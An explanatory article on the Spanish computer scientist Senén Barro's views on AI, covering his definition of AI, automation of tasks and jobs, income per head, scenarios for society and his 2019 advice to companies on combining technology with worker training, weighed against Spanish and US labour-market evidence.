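# Senén Barro on AI's effects on work, economy and society in Spain

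## Who is Senén Barro, and how does he explain AI to the public?

Senén Barro Ameneiro is a Spanish computer scientist who researches artificial intelligence (AI) and writes and lectures about it for the public in Spanish and Galician, the language of Galicia in north-western Spain. He has a doctorate in physics and is professor of computer science and AI at the University of Santiago de Compostela, where he was rector from 2002 to 2010. He is now scientific director of CiTIUS, the university's research centre for intelligent technologies. *Senén Barro*, a profile by the think tank Real Instituto Elcano, also lists him as a founding partner of two university spin-offs, Situm Technologies and InVerbis, and as author or editor of seven books.

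Barro has produced more than 300 scientific publications and over 500 media articles, according to *lecture IA* (2026), a notice from the University of Porto's computer science department (DCC). Much of the scientific work is technical. Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's *Publicacións de SENEN BARRO AMENEIRO* lists several papers on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending model updates without sharing their raw data. It also lists a 2023 review of how schools teach AI literacy, which means understanding AI well enough to use it sensibly and know one's rights and duties.

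His views on AI and society come from a smaller set of texts and talks:

- October 2000: Barro Ameneiro (2000), in *Os computadores do século pasado* ("The computers of the last century"), described the computer as a tool that amplifies the brain, much as a telescope amplifies sight.
- October 2017: a lecture on employment, Barro (2017).
- 2019: an article on companies and their workers.
- 2020: a chapter on trust in intelligent machines, which appears in Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's *Publicacións nas que colabora con JOSE MARIA ALONSO MORAL*, a list of his work with that colleague.
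- 2021: Foro Económico de Galicia's *Unha estratexia en IA para a empresa galega* (2021), a report on an AI strategy for Galician companies that he directed with the finance professor Luis Otero González.
- 2022: an interview in the monthly *Tempos Novos* on surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from personal data.
- 2023: a keynote on AI in universities, Barro (2023), and the introduction to a public lecture series, Barro Ameneiro (2023), in *Intelixencia artificial*.
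- 2024: an article in *Vanguardia Dossier* with the title "¿Hay que tener miedo a la IA?" ("Should we be afraid of AI?").
- 2025: Barro Ameneiro (2025), in *¿Qué le pide la inteligencia artificial al derecho?* ("What does artificial intelligence ask of the law?"), expanded a talk he had given to legal philosophers in March 2024.
- 2026: the book *Poden pensar as máquinas?* ("Can machines think?") and a book chapter.

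Barro speaks to varied audiences. The 2023 series, whose programme is the Real Academia Galega de Ciencias' *Intelixencia Artificial* (2023), ran over four afternoons in Santiago, Ferrol and A Coruña. In his introduction, Barro addressed it to interested people who were mostly not specialists. In November 2025 he spoke at a seminar on ethics and AI that, according to CITIC's *Amparo Alonso analyses the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), drew more than two hundred business leaders, executives and academics.

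### His definition of AI

Barro thinks nobody will ever produce a complete and final definition of AI, but he uses his own to draw attention to what he considers most important. In the law article, he says a system has "a certain degree" of artificial intelligence on three grounds.

- Autonomy and richness of behaviour, both to a significant extent, in settings that are complex and changing. A thermostat acts on its own, but it has two responses and one thing to measure. A self-driving car has to cope with rain, cyclists and roadworks.
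- The ability to learn from experience.
- A high level of competence at solving problems in specialised fields of human knowledge.

He joins the last two with "and/or", so learning is optional. The definition therefore includes the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules supplied by human specialists and, in most cases, learned nothing. A system can meet the definition to a greater or lesser degree, depending only on what it can do, not on whether it understands or experiences anything.

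Barro gives little argument against the official definitions of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised its definition in 2023 to describe an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Barro says only that this does not strike him as especially apt. He also cites the European Commission's expert group, which in 2018 defined AI as systems that behave intelligently by analysing their environment and acting with some autonomy towards specific goals. He considers the definition in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, no better than the others, and expects that the speed of the field may soon force a revision.

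The wording he attributes to the Act names particular techniques (machine learning, or logic and knowledge), as an earlier draft did. Article 3 of the adopted Act omits them and closely follows the OECD text, so his objection to one definition now largely applies to the other.

A plausible reason for his dissatisfaction is that the OECD wording describes how a system infers outputs from inputs, and so covers weak and powerful systems alike. His own wording ranks systems by ability, which seems better for explaining AI to a lay audience. But a regulator has to decide whether a given product falls under the law, and "a certain degree" would be hard to apply in court.

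### Tasks, human capital and language models

One of three ideas that recur in Barro's writing about work is that machines automate tasks, not jobs, as he put it on a slide in 2017. A machine takes over one of the activities that make up a job. For example, if a clerk enters invoices, chases late payers and answers questions from suppliers, software that reads invoices removes only the first activity. The job may survive in a changed form, or the employer may find that two clerks can now do the work of three, so employment may still fall.

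In the booklet that Barro Ameneiro introduced in 2023, Otero González reported that 38% of employment in Galicia was at risk of automation under the method of Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, Oxford researchers who had assessed whole occupations. The share is lower when economists assess individual tasks instead, but Otero González still considered the effect important.

Barro has also coined a blunter rule, the "principle of substitution based on progress", which appears in the 2023 keynote under the question of whether teachers are irreplaceable. According to Barro, if an artificial intelligence would perform an activity better than a natural intelligence, the natural one is liable to be replaced. This is slightly inconsistent with the 2017 slide. The rule compares performance on a single activity, but a teacher who could be replaced under it does many other things besides the one a machine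 does better. The rule is also quite different from the 2000 essay, in which the computer extended human abilities.

Human capital is economists' term for workers' skills and knowledge, which education and training can improve. With automation, a skill loses its market value once a machine supplies it cheaply, while skills that complement the machine may become more valuable. Otero González was cautious about most of his forecasts, but he had no doubt that workers will have to retrain, either for different work ("reskilling") or to a higher level in their present work ("upskilling").

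A large language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers give it an enormous quantity of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The trained model can continue almost any text, and further training enables it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

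Such models need a lot of good text and computing power, which puts smaller languages at a disadvantage, as the CiTIUS linguist Pablo Gamallo explained in the 2023 series. The Nós project, which Barro leads, builds data and models for Galician, partly with the help of Portuguese. In the abstract of *A intelixencia artificial tomou a palabra* ("Artificial intelligence has taken the floor"), a talk to a symposium on the Galician language, Barro Ameneiro (2025) credited current systems with fluency, coherence and some creativity. He admits that he did not foresee them. In the law article, he writes that not even researchers in the field could anticipate the boom in generative AI, and that machines already match or surpass people at some language tasks.

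His habit as a populariser is to take a familiar comparison and amend it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called AI the new electricity; in 2023 Barro Ameneiro thought that perhaps exaggerated, though he expected AI to be among the most transformative technologies of all, if not the most. By 2025 he had dropped the caution and ranked it first among human inventions, with an exception for language. The usual account of the AI boom credits better algorithms, more computing power and more data. He adds investment, without which the field would in his view be almost where it was a decade earlier. For scale he likes a picture: an Nvidia chip has 200 billion transistors and Intel's 4004 of 1971 had 2,300, so if walking had improved as much, a single step would go twice round the world. (The ratio is about 87 million, so the step has to be a long one.)

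### *Poden pensar as máquinas?*

Barro's 2026 book is an essay for general readers. According to CiTIUS's announcement, *“Can machines think?” Senén Barro presents his new essay on artificial intelligence*, it covers what AI is and how it emerged, how brains and computers are alike and different, and how far machines can go in learning and making decisions. CiTIUS scheduled the launch for 4 March 2026 at the Follas Novas bookshop in Santiago, with the journalist Tania Fernández Lombao and the editor Henrique Alvarellos. A seminar in Porto on 26 March also covered whether AI is truly intelligent and whether machines will reach superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of humans.

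On 15 October Barro was due to give a talk with the same title as the book in the Galician town of Pontedeume, at the invitation of a local cultural association, the Ateneo Fernán Martís. Código Cero's *Senén Barro falará hoxe en Pontedeume de IA* (2026) announced an analysis of what AI can really do and advice on getting the most from it in a safe, rational, conscious and democratic way.

None of these announcements includes Barro's answer to the question in the title or mentions a Spanish edition alongside the Galician one. In other texts, he has remarked more than once that machines give better and better answers while people still ask the questions that matter most. This describes the present division of labour and is compatible with either answer.

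Barro takes a firmer position on machine consciousness. He considers it a real possibility that AI systems will one day acquire some type of consciousness, and he wants lawyers to start thinking about it, if only in the abstract. He thinks regulation would be premature because the idea is still science fiction. He does not say when it might happen, what consciousness is or how to test for it. His belief also leaves open whether machines think, since a system might reason well without experiencing anything.

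### Gurus and experts

Barro complains in the same article that AI's fame has produced a crowd of supposed gurus. Some always predict that a superintelligence will annihilate humanity, while others promise that AI will cure every ill, including death. He says real experts, each from their own profession, have a duty to tell the public the truth simply and rigorously. The more noise there is, the louder and more clearly they must speak, because a misinformed society is, in his words, "a condemned society". He does not claim to speak for his colleagues, and notes that many of them reject the legal limits on AI that he supports.

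In a podcast debate with the political philosopher Daniel Innerarity and the archbishop of Santiago, Barro warned of misinformation, growing inequality and what he calls "cognitive delegation". CiTIUS's *'Singular Minds' returns, the podcast that explores the impact of Artificial Intelligence* describes this as the risk that people lose their most distinctive abilities by handing them over to machines without noticing. The episode's page, CiTIUS's *Why do we care so much about AI?*, also lists technological unemployment, the weakening of democracy and autonomous weapons among the subjects debated.

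Some talk about superintelligence fits his complaint. A January 2026 essay by the philosopher Antonio Diéguez in Letras Libres describes a meeting of engineers, investors and philosophers at which one guest proposed building a superintelligence that could learn to do good by itself. Under this plan, humanity would not survive but would leave a morally capable heir.

Other Spanish specialists go further than Barro did in 2025. In *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades* (Agencia SINC, September 2026), three leading experts call talk of extinction a smokescreen for immediate problems and want developers held legally responsible for recent hacks by language models. The same month, Cristian Canton, who directs AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, said in an interview, *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (del Castillo, 2026), that the real risk is misuse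 by people with bad intentions.

Spanish press coverage gives both camps some support. *Inteligencia artificial en el debate público*, a study of 2,705 texts from six newspapers in the year after ChatGPT's release, concludes that portraying AI as an uncontrollable force obscures human responsibility for it. It also found people who play down the risks and try to discredit those who raise them.

Barro's division between gurus and experts is hard to apply to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn about AI and did much of the founding work on modern neural networks. If expertise is a reason to listen to someone, their warnings deserve a hearing. Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, an essay prompted by interviews with the two men (Bengio's in May 2026), stresses that the warnings come from architects of the technology and not from outside critics.

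Expert forecasts can be wrong, but there is a second argument for taking catastrophe seriously. Nobody knows how far AI will develop, and the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* found no consensus in 2024. If we cannot rule out disaster, the size of the harm matters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which would justify expensive precautions. The standard objection is that the same calculation would justify precautions against any imaginable catastrophe, so the argument needs independent grounds for thinking that the chance is not vanishingly small.

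Barro is not well placed to rule out annihilation by AI, since he concedes that his field failed to foresee its largest recent advance and believes that conscious machines are possible. But that failure is also a reason to doubt anyone who is certain of doom. His article attacks the certainty of the gurus, whose stories "always" end in annihilation. He does not give a figure for the risk himself.

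## What does he think automation will do to jobs and incomes?

Barro's argument about jobs and incomes comes mainly from *El empleo en un mundo de personas y máquinas* ("Employment in a world of people and machines"), a lecture he gave on 5 October 2017. In it, he sorted the tasks that machines can do, broke national income per head into its parts and mapped eight ways a society might turn out. Only the slides survive, and they contain headings, diagrams and short phrases but not what he said, so some of the steps linking his points are inferred.

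### A machine for every kind of task

One table classifies tasks as manual or cognitive, and as systematic or non-systematic. Systematic tasks follow a structured, repeatable procedure, while non-systematic ones vary and call for judgement. Barro put an existing technology in each cell.

| | Systematic | Non-systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Robots that weld and assemble in factories | Robots that explore open terrain |
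| Cognitive | Expert systems that assess the risk of bank loans | Systems that write news stories |

He filled the cells one slide at a time, starting with welding robots and ending with news-writing systems. A welding robot repeats the same movements on parts that arrive in the same position, while an exploration robot has to find its way over unprepared ground. An expert system for loans applies a bank's rules to an applicant's income and debts. Writing news has no such procedure in principle, but the systems of 2017 mostly slotted sports scores and company results into templates. News writing was therefore his weakest example at the time, though language models have since made it a good one.

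Economists already had a very similar table. In 2003 David Autor and colleagues divided tasks into routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive. Rodríguez-Fernández (2026) summarises their findings in *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en España*, a paper for the savings banks' research foundation Funcas. Computers displaced people from routine tasks of both kinds but complemented them in non-routine cognitive work, for example by making an analyst with a spreadsheet more valuable. In Barro's version, machines can do some of the work in every cell. But one example per cell is weak evidence, since a machine that writes football reports may be useless for most other work that calls for judgement.

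Near the end of the lecture, Barro says that machines automate tasks, not jobs. Forecasts based on tasks are much lower than those based on whole occupations, such as Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation.

Barro and the economist Sara de la Rica later presented this disagreement in their slides for a 2020 talk, *Innomatización* (de la Rica and Barro, 2020). They compared Frey and Osborne's figure, which they gave as 49%, with an estimate of 9% for OECD countries and the OECD's own estimate of 22% for Spain. They concluded that the net effect on employment was uncertain. According to Rodríguez-Fernández, the OECD put the real risk of automation in Spain at only 5.9% in 2024. The OECD published its 22% and 5.9% figures within about five years of each other, and neither is much use unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

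Even a low figure is only partly reassuring, because a company can keep an occupation but employ fewer people in it, as with the invoice clerks. Whether it cuts jobs depends largely on whether it can sell more.

### Income per head

Barro then turned to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The lettering of his equation is damaged in the slides, but he evidently split GDP per head into two ratios and then into three. The likely reading, which is a reconstruction, is:

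GDP per head = output per hour × hours per worker × workers per inhabitant

This is true by definition, because the hours and the workers cancel out. It shows what else has to change when machines raise output per hour, but it can't be used to make predictions.

Imagine a country where an hour of work produces €60, each worker puts in 1,600 hours a year and 45% of the population has a job. Its GDP per head is €43,200. Now suppose machines raise output per hour to €90.

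| | Output per hour | Hours per worker | Workers per inhabitant | GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | €60 | 1,600 | 0.45 | €43,200 |
| Same output, shorter hours | €90 | about 1,067 | 0.45 | €43,200 |
| Same output, fewer workers | €90 | 1,600 | 0.30 | €43,200 |
| More output | €90 | 1,600 | 0.45 | €64,800 |

If total output stays fixed, either everyone works a third less or a third of the workers lose their jobs, which would be 1.5 million people in a population of ten million. GDP per head is the same in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal the job losses. It also doesn't show who receives the money, which might go mostly to the owners of the machines.

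This is probably why, in his closing remarks, Barro predicts that GDP per head will depend more and more on machines and then briefly mentions "distribution of human work" and "organisation of time".

Historically, output in rich countries has risen while working hours have fallen. Annual hours per worker in Spain fell by about 300, or 17%, between the mid-1980s and 2023, according to the journal Oikonomics. Part of that fall came from taking productivity gains as leisure, and part from changes such as the shift towards services.

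The example's 50% jump is also far larger than economists have forecast from AI. Fundación Pablo VI's *Síntesis de la sesión del 8 de mayo de 2025* (2025) records that Rafael Doménech of BBVA Research, the bank's economics department, told a seminar in May 2025 that he expected a gain of 2.7% for Spain over ten years. This figure is for total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. If output per hour rose by the same percentage, the €60 would become about €61.60, and workers could produce the same amount in about 42 fewer hours a year, roughly one working week.

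The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a lower figure for the United States of at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect by the average cost saving on each. This method produces a higher figure as AI becomes able to do more, so his 2024 estimate may already be too low.

### The eight-outcome map

The map has three factors, each low or high: the adoption of technology, education, and one that Barro labelled "Pragmática" (roughly, "pragmatics"). That gives eight combinations, and he named eight outcomes:

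- general socio-economic crisis
- collective impoverishment
- job destruction and rising inequality
- job destruction with palliative measures
- emigration and underuse of skilled people
- concentration of employment in certain sectors
- creation of wealth with rising inequality
- higher productivity with social balance.

The slide's text does not show which outcome belongs to which combination. Skilled people presumably emigrate when education is high and technology adoption is low, and social balance presumably requires all three factors to be high. The other pairings are much less obvious.

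Barro does not explain "Pragmática" on the slides either. The nearest parallel is a cube he drew for companies in the 2020 talk with de la Rica. Its axes are the adoption of intelligent technologies, investment in human capital and leadership by management. If the two diagrams correspond, "Pragmática" may mean something like a country's ability to manage the change well. This reading would fit the mention of palliative measures, but it is still a guess.

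Only one of the eight outcomes is plainly good, but the map is not a case against automation, since a country that adopts little technology is also likely to end up poor or lose its graduates. Barro had already taken this view in a June 2015 talk, where he said that a country which sees cheap labour as its future has no future, as reported by Universidad de Burgos (2015).

The map is a weak forecasting tool. Barro attached no probabilities, and the slide does not show how much education counts as "high". The factors also affect one another. *La adopción de la inteligencia artificial en las empresas españolas* (Fernández Cerezo, Hidalgo and Izquierdo, 2025), which reports a survey of companies by Spain's central bank, found that a shortage of skilled labour was one of the main obstacles to adopting AI. A country with poor education may therefore struggle to reach the half of the map where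 adoption is high.

### Have we been here before?

Barro asked this question on another slide and gave six reasons for doubt. AI drives this wave, it automates medium- and high-level tasks, the process is fast, and displaced workers are hard to place elsewhere. He also listed employment in "sectors that can accelerate the process", which may mean that the new jobs are in the industries that build the automation. The last item, wishful thinking about the subject, is more a complaint about other commentators than a reason.

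Barro seems to argue that earlier machines took over simpler work and people moved to harder work, from fields to factories and then to offices, often over generations. If machines now take over office work within a decade or two, a 50-year-old accountant who loses their job has less time to retrain and fewer jobs to move into.

Six months before Barro's lecture, the economist Josep Pijoan-Mas gave a public talk on whether fear of mass unemployment from robots was justified. In *Cambio Tecnológico y el Futuro del Empleo*, Pijoan-Mas (2017) answered no, "but with caution". He found no net destruction of employment in 150 years of technical change. He said jobs move to sectors where productivity grows more slowly. When machines make food cheap, for example, people do not eat ten times as much, but spend the money on restaurants and care, which still need many workers. In the booklet that Barro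 introduced in 2023, his colleague Otero González also expected automation to create more jobs than it destroyed, based on the historical record.

The disagreement is about whether such sectors will still exist. If AI and robots became better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, displaced workers would have nowhere to move, and 150 years of evidence from more limited machines would be a poor guide. If people were still better or cheaper at many tasks, displaced workers could continue to move to other sectors, as they have in the past.

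Doménech (2026), in *IA y empleo, ¿señales tempranas de ajuste?*, argues that over two centuries general-purpose technologies, those with uses across the whole economy, raised productivity and incomes without permanently raising unemployment. He expects that pattern to continue. He accepts two of Barro's premises from 2017, that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies and that it reaches cognitive tasks that used to protect many white-collar jobs, but he rejects the idea that mass unemployment has begun. He thinks the danger for Spain is adopting AI with too little training and too little reorganisation of companies, which is close to Barro's view.

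At the 2025 seminar, the engineer and philosopher Raúl González Fabre doubted that history is much of a guide here. According to Fundación Pablo VI, he compared technology and society's capacity to adapt to two racehorses, and thought the gap between them could widen until something breaks. He added that employment became most people's main source of income only fairly recently. He thought AI might abolish employment but not work, since people would still do useful things but no longer have to do them for a wage.

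The legal philosopher José Luis Rey Pérez also expects deep change, and says in *Inteligencia artificial y transformaciones en la concepción tradicional del trabajo* (2026) that no earlier technological revolution matched the scale of this one. He expects workers with few qualifications to lose their jobs first because they do most of the repetitive work. That prediction looks doubtful for generative AI. The exposure index that Rodríguez-Fernández uses compares the abilities each occupation needs with what AI can do, and the more exposed occupations tend to pay more and require more education. High exposure does not prove that those workers will be dismissed, but the pattern fits Barro's reference to medium- and high-level tasks better than it fits Rey Pérez's prediction.

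Barro's last argument is that states, not markets, must set certain rules in the new economy. He does not name the rules on the slide, and he argues for regulating AI itself mostly in later texts. He may mean rules on working hours, since he had just raised the sharing of work and time.

The equation suggests one reason markets might handle this badly. A company that needs a third fewer hours can shorten everyone's week or dismiss a third of its staff. Because recruitment, training and supervision cost money per person, dismissals will often be cheaper for the company, and the public pays the unemployment benefit. One objection to a compulsory cut in hours is that it could also prevent the growth in the last row of the table, where everyone keeps the same hours and the country becomes 50% richer.

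Rey Pérez is more specific than Barro. He proposes shorter and better-shared working time, continuous training, and exploring a basic income or taxes on automation. The trade unionist Oliver Roethig, who also spoke at the seminar, agreed that the market alone would not produce an inclusive result, but wanted unions and employers to negotiate much of the response. This is compatible with Barro's view, since he listed employers, unions and universities alongside governments among those who face the challenge.

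### The Spanish evidence so far

Spanish companies are taking up AI quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, 33.6% of those with ten or more employees used it, according to the *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2026) by INE, the national statistics institute. The same survey had put the share at 21.1% a year earlier.

| Firms with ten or more employees that use AI | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
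|---|---|---|
| All | 21.1% | 33.6% |
| Services | 25.7% | 38.2% |
| Industry | 17.5% | 29.1% |
| Construction | 11.4% | 22.6% |

The comparison is approximate because INE (2025) announced a new classification of economic activities for the 2026 results. The new classification probably did not inflate the AI figure, since use of paid cloud computing fell from 44.3% to 39.4% between the same two surveys. A more serious limitation is that the surveys count a company as an AI user whether it has reorganised its whole business around AI or only uses it to write advertisements.

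Employment has grown at the same time. Spain ended 2025 with 22,463,300 people in work, the most in its history, and unemployment below 10% for the first time since early 2008. Rodríguez-Fernández warns against treating this as proof that AI is harmless, since other causes of growth could hide job losses from AI.

Some industries exposed to AI are shrinking. Employment in telecommunications, programming and information services fell by 6.4% in the year to early 2026, and programming and IT consultancy lost 23,400 workers. But Doménech points to finance, which is about as exposed and grew by 10.3%. He suspects that technology companies hired too many people after the pandemic. Employment in information and communications was still 36.6% above its level at the end of 2019, compared with 11.6% for the whole economy.

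His figures for output per hour are more informative. If AI were replacing programmers on a large scale, the remaining workers should produce more per hour, but value added per hour in information and communications was about the same as before the pandemic. This is evidence against large-scale replacement so far, although falling software prices could hide some of the gain.

Fernández Cerezo and colleagues report that 80% of companies in the central bank's survey thought AI would not affect employment, and that those already using it expected a positive effect. They also found that few companies used AI to automate tasks. Barro might call the companies' answers wishful thinking. Managers' expectations in 2025 are also weak evidence about employment in 2035.

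Rodríguez-Fernández estimates a gross loss of 1.7 to 2.3 million jobs over ten years, about 8% to 10% of current employment. In his model, he applies the index of exposure to Spanish occupations. He assumes that AI could automate 22% of tasks in the more exposed occupations, that employers will automate 65% of the exposed tasks within the decade, and that 21% of companies use AI.

The last assumption was out of date within months. Rodríguez-Fernández also reduces the American exposure scores by 18% to fit Spain and says he has no empirical basis for that number.

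The gross figure leaves out new jobs. *Artificial intelligence and the labor market in Spain* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), an English article on the same work, puts the net loss at about 400,000 after the creation of 1.61 million jobs. The staffing company Randstad had published both figures in 2024, so the estimates are probably not independent. That loss would be under 2% of employment, spread over ten years. It would be painful for those affected but far from Barro's general crisis.

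The strongest sign of trouble is among young workers in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Doménech interprets the American evidence as showing that companies are mostly hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff, and that the tasks on which beginners used to learn are disappearing.

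Facius and Iacono (2026), however, found only small, statistically insignificant declines for young workers in exposed occupations in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*. When they reran part of their analysis as if generative AI had arrived earlier than it did, the apparent effects were larger for most age groups. This suggests that at least some of the decline began before the technology arrived.

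If the American result holds up, Barro was right in 2017 to worry about higher-level tasks, but relocating displaced workers is not yet the main problem. The American result also fits badly with the 2020 talk, in which de la Rica and Barro listed young, digitally skilled people among the winners and low-skilled workers over 45 among the losers.

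## What does he advise companies to do with machines and workers?

Barro advises companies to invest in intelligent technologies and in their workers' skills at the same time. He made the case in *People and Machines*, an article for managers that he wrote with Thomas H. Davenport, a professor of information technology and management at Babson College in Massachusetts, where Barro was a visiting scholar. It was the lead article in *Making Good on the Promise of AI*, a special report that MIT Sloan Management Review published in summer 2019.

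Over the previous four years, the two men had done research or consulting at more than 50 companies with AI projects. They disclose that both founded or advised AI start-ups, and that Davenport had worked on surveys for the consulting firm Deloitte. They do not explain how they chose the companies or how many did well, so most of their advice rests on experience rather than a test.

Barro and Davenport base much of their argument on two surveys. In a 2017 Deloitte survey of 250 executives, only 7% said cutting staff was their main aim for AI. Barro and Davenport present this as part of a shift in expectations, from jobs disappearing to jobs changing. In a McKinsey survey published in January 2018, only 16% of executives felt "very prepared" for the skills gaps that automation might create. Yet 64% of the American executives and 70% of the European ones thought they would have to retrain or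 replace at least a quarter of their workers.

The 7% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Executives may be reluctant to say in a survey that they want to dismiss people, and a company that aims only to cut costs can still end up with fewer staff. The McKinsey question also combines "retrain" and "replace", which have very different outcomes for workers.

### From tools to machines with their own goals

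Barro and Davenport rank intelligent technologies by how much they do without a person.

| Level of autonomy | Examples given in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Supports a human worker | GPS navigators |
| Automates a task under human supervision | Medical diagnosis, fraud detection |
| Acts alone under precise guidelines | Automated financial trading, mobile robots in industry |
| Acts alone under general guidelines | Self-driving cars |
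| Sets its own objectives | Autonomous weapons |

The authors call the first level a tool, not automation, because a taxi driver with GPS still does the driving. At the second level, a diagnostic system can read an X-ray, but a radiologist still decides which images to take, compares the result with the patient's records and discusses it with the patient. Barro made the same point about tasks and jobs in 2017.

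His harshest example, at the third level, is Changying Precision Technology, a Chinese maker of mobile phone parts that replaced 90% of the workers in one plant with robots in 2015. The company reported that output more than doubled and defects fell by 80%. Barro and Davenport consider this unusual and offer Amazon as the more typical case, since it hired more than 300,000 people after buying a maker of warehouse robots. They date the purchase to 2018, but it happened in 2012. Amazon's sales also grew greatly in those years, so the hiring doesn't show how the robots changed the number of workers needed per parcel.

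The example for the top level is doubtful. The weapons in the article choose where, when and against whom to use force, but they do so to carry out an aim that someone gave them, much as a self-driving car picks its own route to an address.

Since 2019, the fourth level has grown to include AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps of a piece of work by themselves. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. Of those at organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said their employer was using agents beyond the trial stage in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier.

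In the article, Barro and Davenport use chess to show how people's roles will keep changing. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on knowledge that human experts supplied. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from the rules alone by playing against itself, and found strategies that people could then study. Barro and Davenport find this encouraging, but AlphaZero is an odd model for a partnership because it needed no human partner to play well. Chess players still earn a living because the public likes to watch people play, whereas few customers would pay extra to have a person process their insurance claim.

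### Four kinds of company

The article centres on four scenarios, which depend on how much a company invests in technology and in human capital.

| | Little invested in people | More invested in people |
|---|---|---|
| **Little invested in technology** | Wealth managers without automated advice lose customers to cheaper rivals | Companies that improve their processes step by step fall behind in productivity and quality |
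| **Heavy investment in technology** | Tesla relies on robots and misses its production goals | General Electric (GE) trains its buyers to use delivery forecasts |

In 2017 Tesla spent heavily on robots to build its Model 3 car and too little on its workers' skills. When the robots could not meet the production goals, managers hired and trained people to do the work. In final assembly, Tesla later gave people the complex tasks and used robots to move goods, lift heavy parts and test seats. Barro and Davenport treat this as a failure to invest in people. It could equally be a failure of the robots, which better training for workers might not have fixed.

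The article's main example of partnership between people and machines comes from GE, where employees buy industrial materials and have to get them to the production line on time. They used to rely on intuition. GE then built models that learn from past deliveries to estimate when materials will arrive, and trained the buyers to understand and improve them. A manager still made the final decision about when to order, but GE expected the system to make these decisions itself eventually, reducing people's role to adjusting it and dealing with problems. The information came from Davenport's interview with an executive at GE's aviation business, and the article reports no results.

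Barro accepts that it can make sense for expensive restaurants and luxury brands to put people first, but says even they should automate supply chains and customer support. He recommends the fourth scenario to all other companies and warns that their survival may depend on it.

McKinsey's data give this some support. Tinkoff and colleagues identified "high performers", about 6% of respondents, who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and described AI's value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. High performers were also more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI. This is roughly the combination Barro advises, although redesigning work is not the same as training workers.

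But the group contains only 92 people, who judged their own success. Profitable companies can also afford more technology and reorganisation, so the profits may have come first.

### Five guidelines

Barro and Davenport say there is no simple recipe, and offer five guidelines:

- Educate senior managers first. Those who underestimate AI miss opportunities, and those who overestimate it waste money and may turn the company against later projects.
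- Draw up a road map for both technology and people, including how to tell staff about possible job cuts.
- Start with projects that are valuable immediately, and be wary of very ambitious ones.
- Build up the company's own staff and do not rely only on consultants or suppliers.
- Plan to keep improving, because the technology will.

The road map's example is Situm, the company Barro co-founded, which locates people and equipment inside buildings. An early customer wanted to track its security guards' routes, and Situm later extended the technology to managing people during fires or assaults. The authors praise the combination of efficiency and safety but do not discuss whether the guards might object to being tracked.

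The third guideline has aged least well. It made sense in 2019, when ambitious projects to treat cancer or give detailed investment advice had failed or run late, and the authors meant it mainly for beginners. But a company can start one small project after another without changing much. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders, only a quarter said their organisation had put 40% or more of its AI experiments into regular use. McKinsey's high performers were 3.3 times as likely as others to want AI to transform their business within three years. A good road map might prevent this problem if the company follows it.

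### A calmer tone than in 2017

The article includes two of the three factors from the 2017 lecture's map of eight outcomes, technology adoption and education (as human capital), but not the third, "Pragmática". If that term meant the ability to manage change, the guideline on educating managers may have replaced it.

In 2017 Barro Ameneiro wanted governments to set certain rules for the new economy and warned that displaced workers would be hard to place elsewhere. In 2019 he and Davenport wrote that AI will certainly eliminate some jobs but "may create as many positions as it kills". They also give the state no role, leaving the response to companies.

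The audience is a simpler explanation than a possible change of mind, since a manager can redesign a job or pay for a course but cannot rewrite labour law. Davenport may also have influenced the tone. He had already presented the book *Only Humans Need Apply* at a conference described in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Learning to Work with Our Increasingly Smart Machines* (2016). The book argues for using machines to extend what workers can do instead of replacing them.

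If Barro did become more optimistic, the change does not seem to have lasted. In the 2020 talk, he and de la Rica called the net effect on employment uncertain, and by 2023 he was presenting his blunter principle of substitution. The 2017 and 2019 positions on jobs are also compatible, since the new jobs may not suit the people who lost the old ones.

### How the forecasts have fared

The forecast about driverless vehicles was good. The authors expected cars to drive themselves in limited areas or special circumstances within two or three years, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. They also reported that many people expected cars to need no human intervention anywhere by about 2030, which looks much harder. Deloitte found that robots and autonomous vehicles advance much faster in controlled places such as warehouses than in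 open, unpredictable ones.

The claim about job numbers is harder to check. Among McKinsey's respondents whose organisations use AI, 14% said AI had reduced total staff over the past year, 8% said it had increased staff, and two-thirds saw little or no change. More respondents reported losses than gains, but these figures don't show how many jobs were lost or gained. Managers have also predicted the effect poorly. A year earlier, 32% had expected a reduction, compared with the 14% who then reported one. Now 39% expect one in the coming year.

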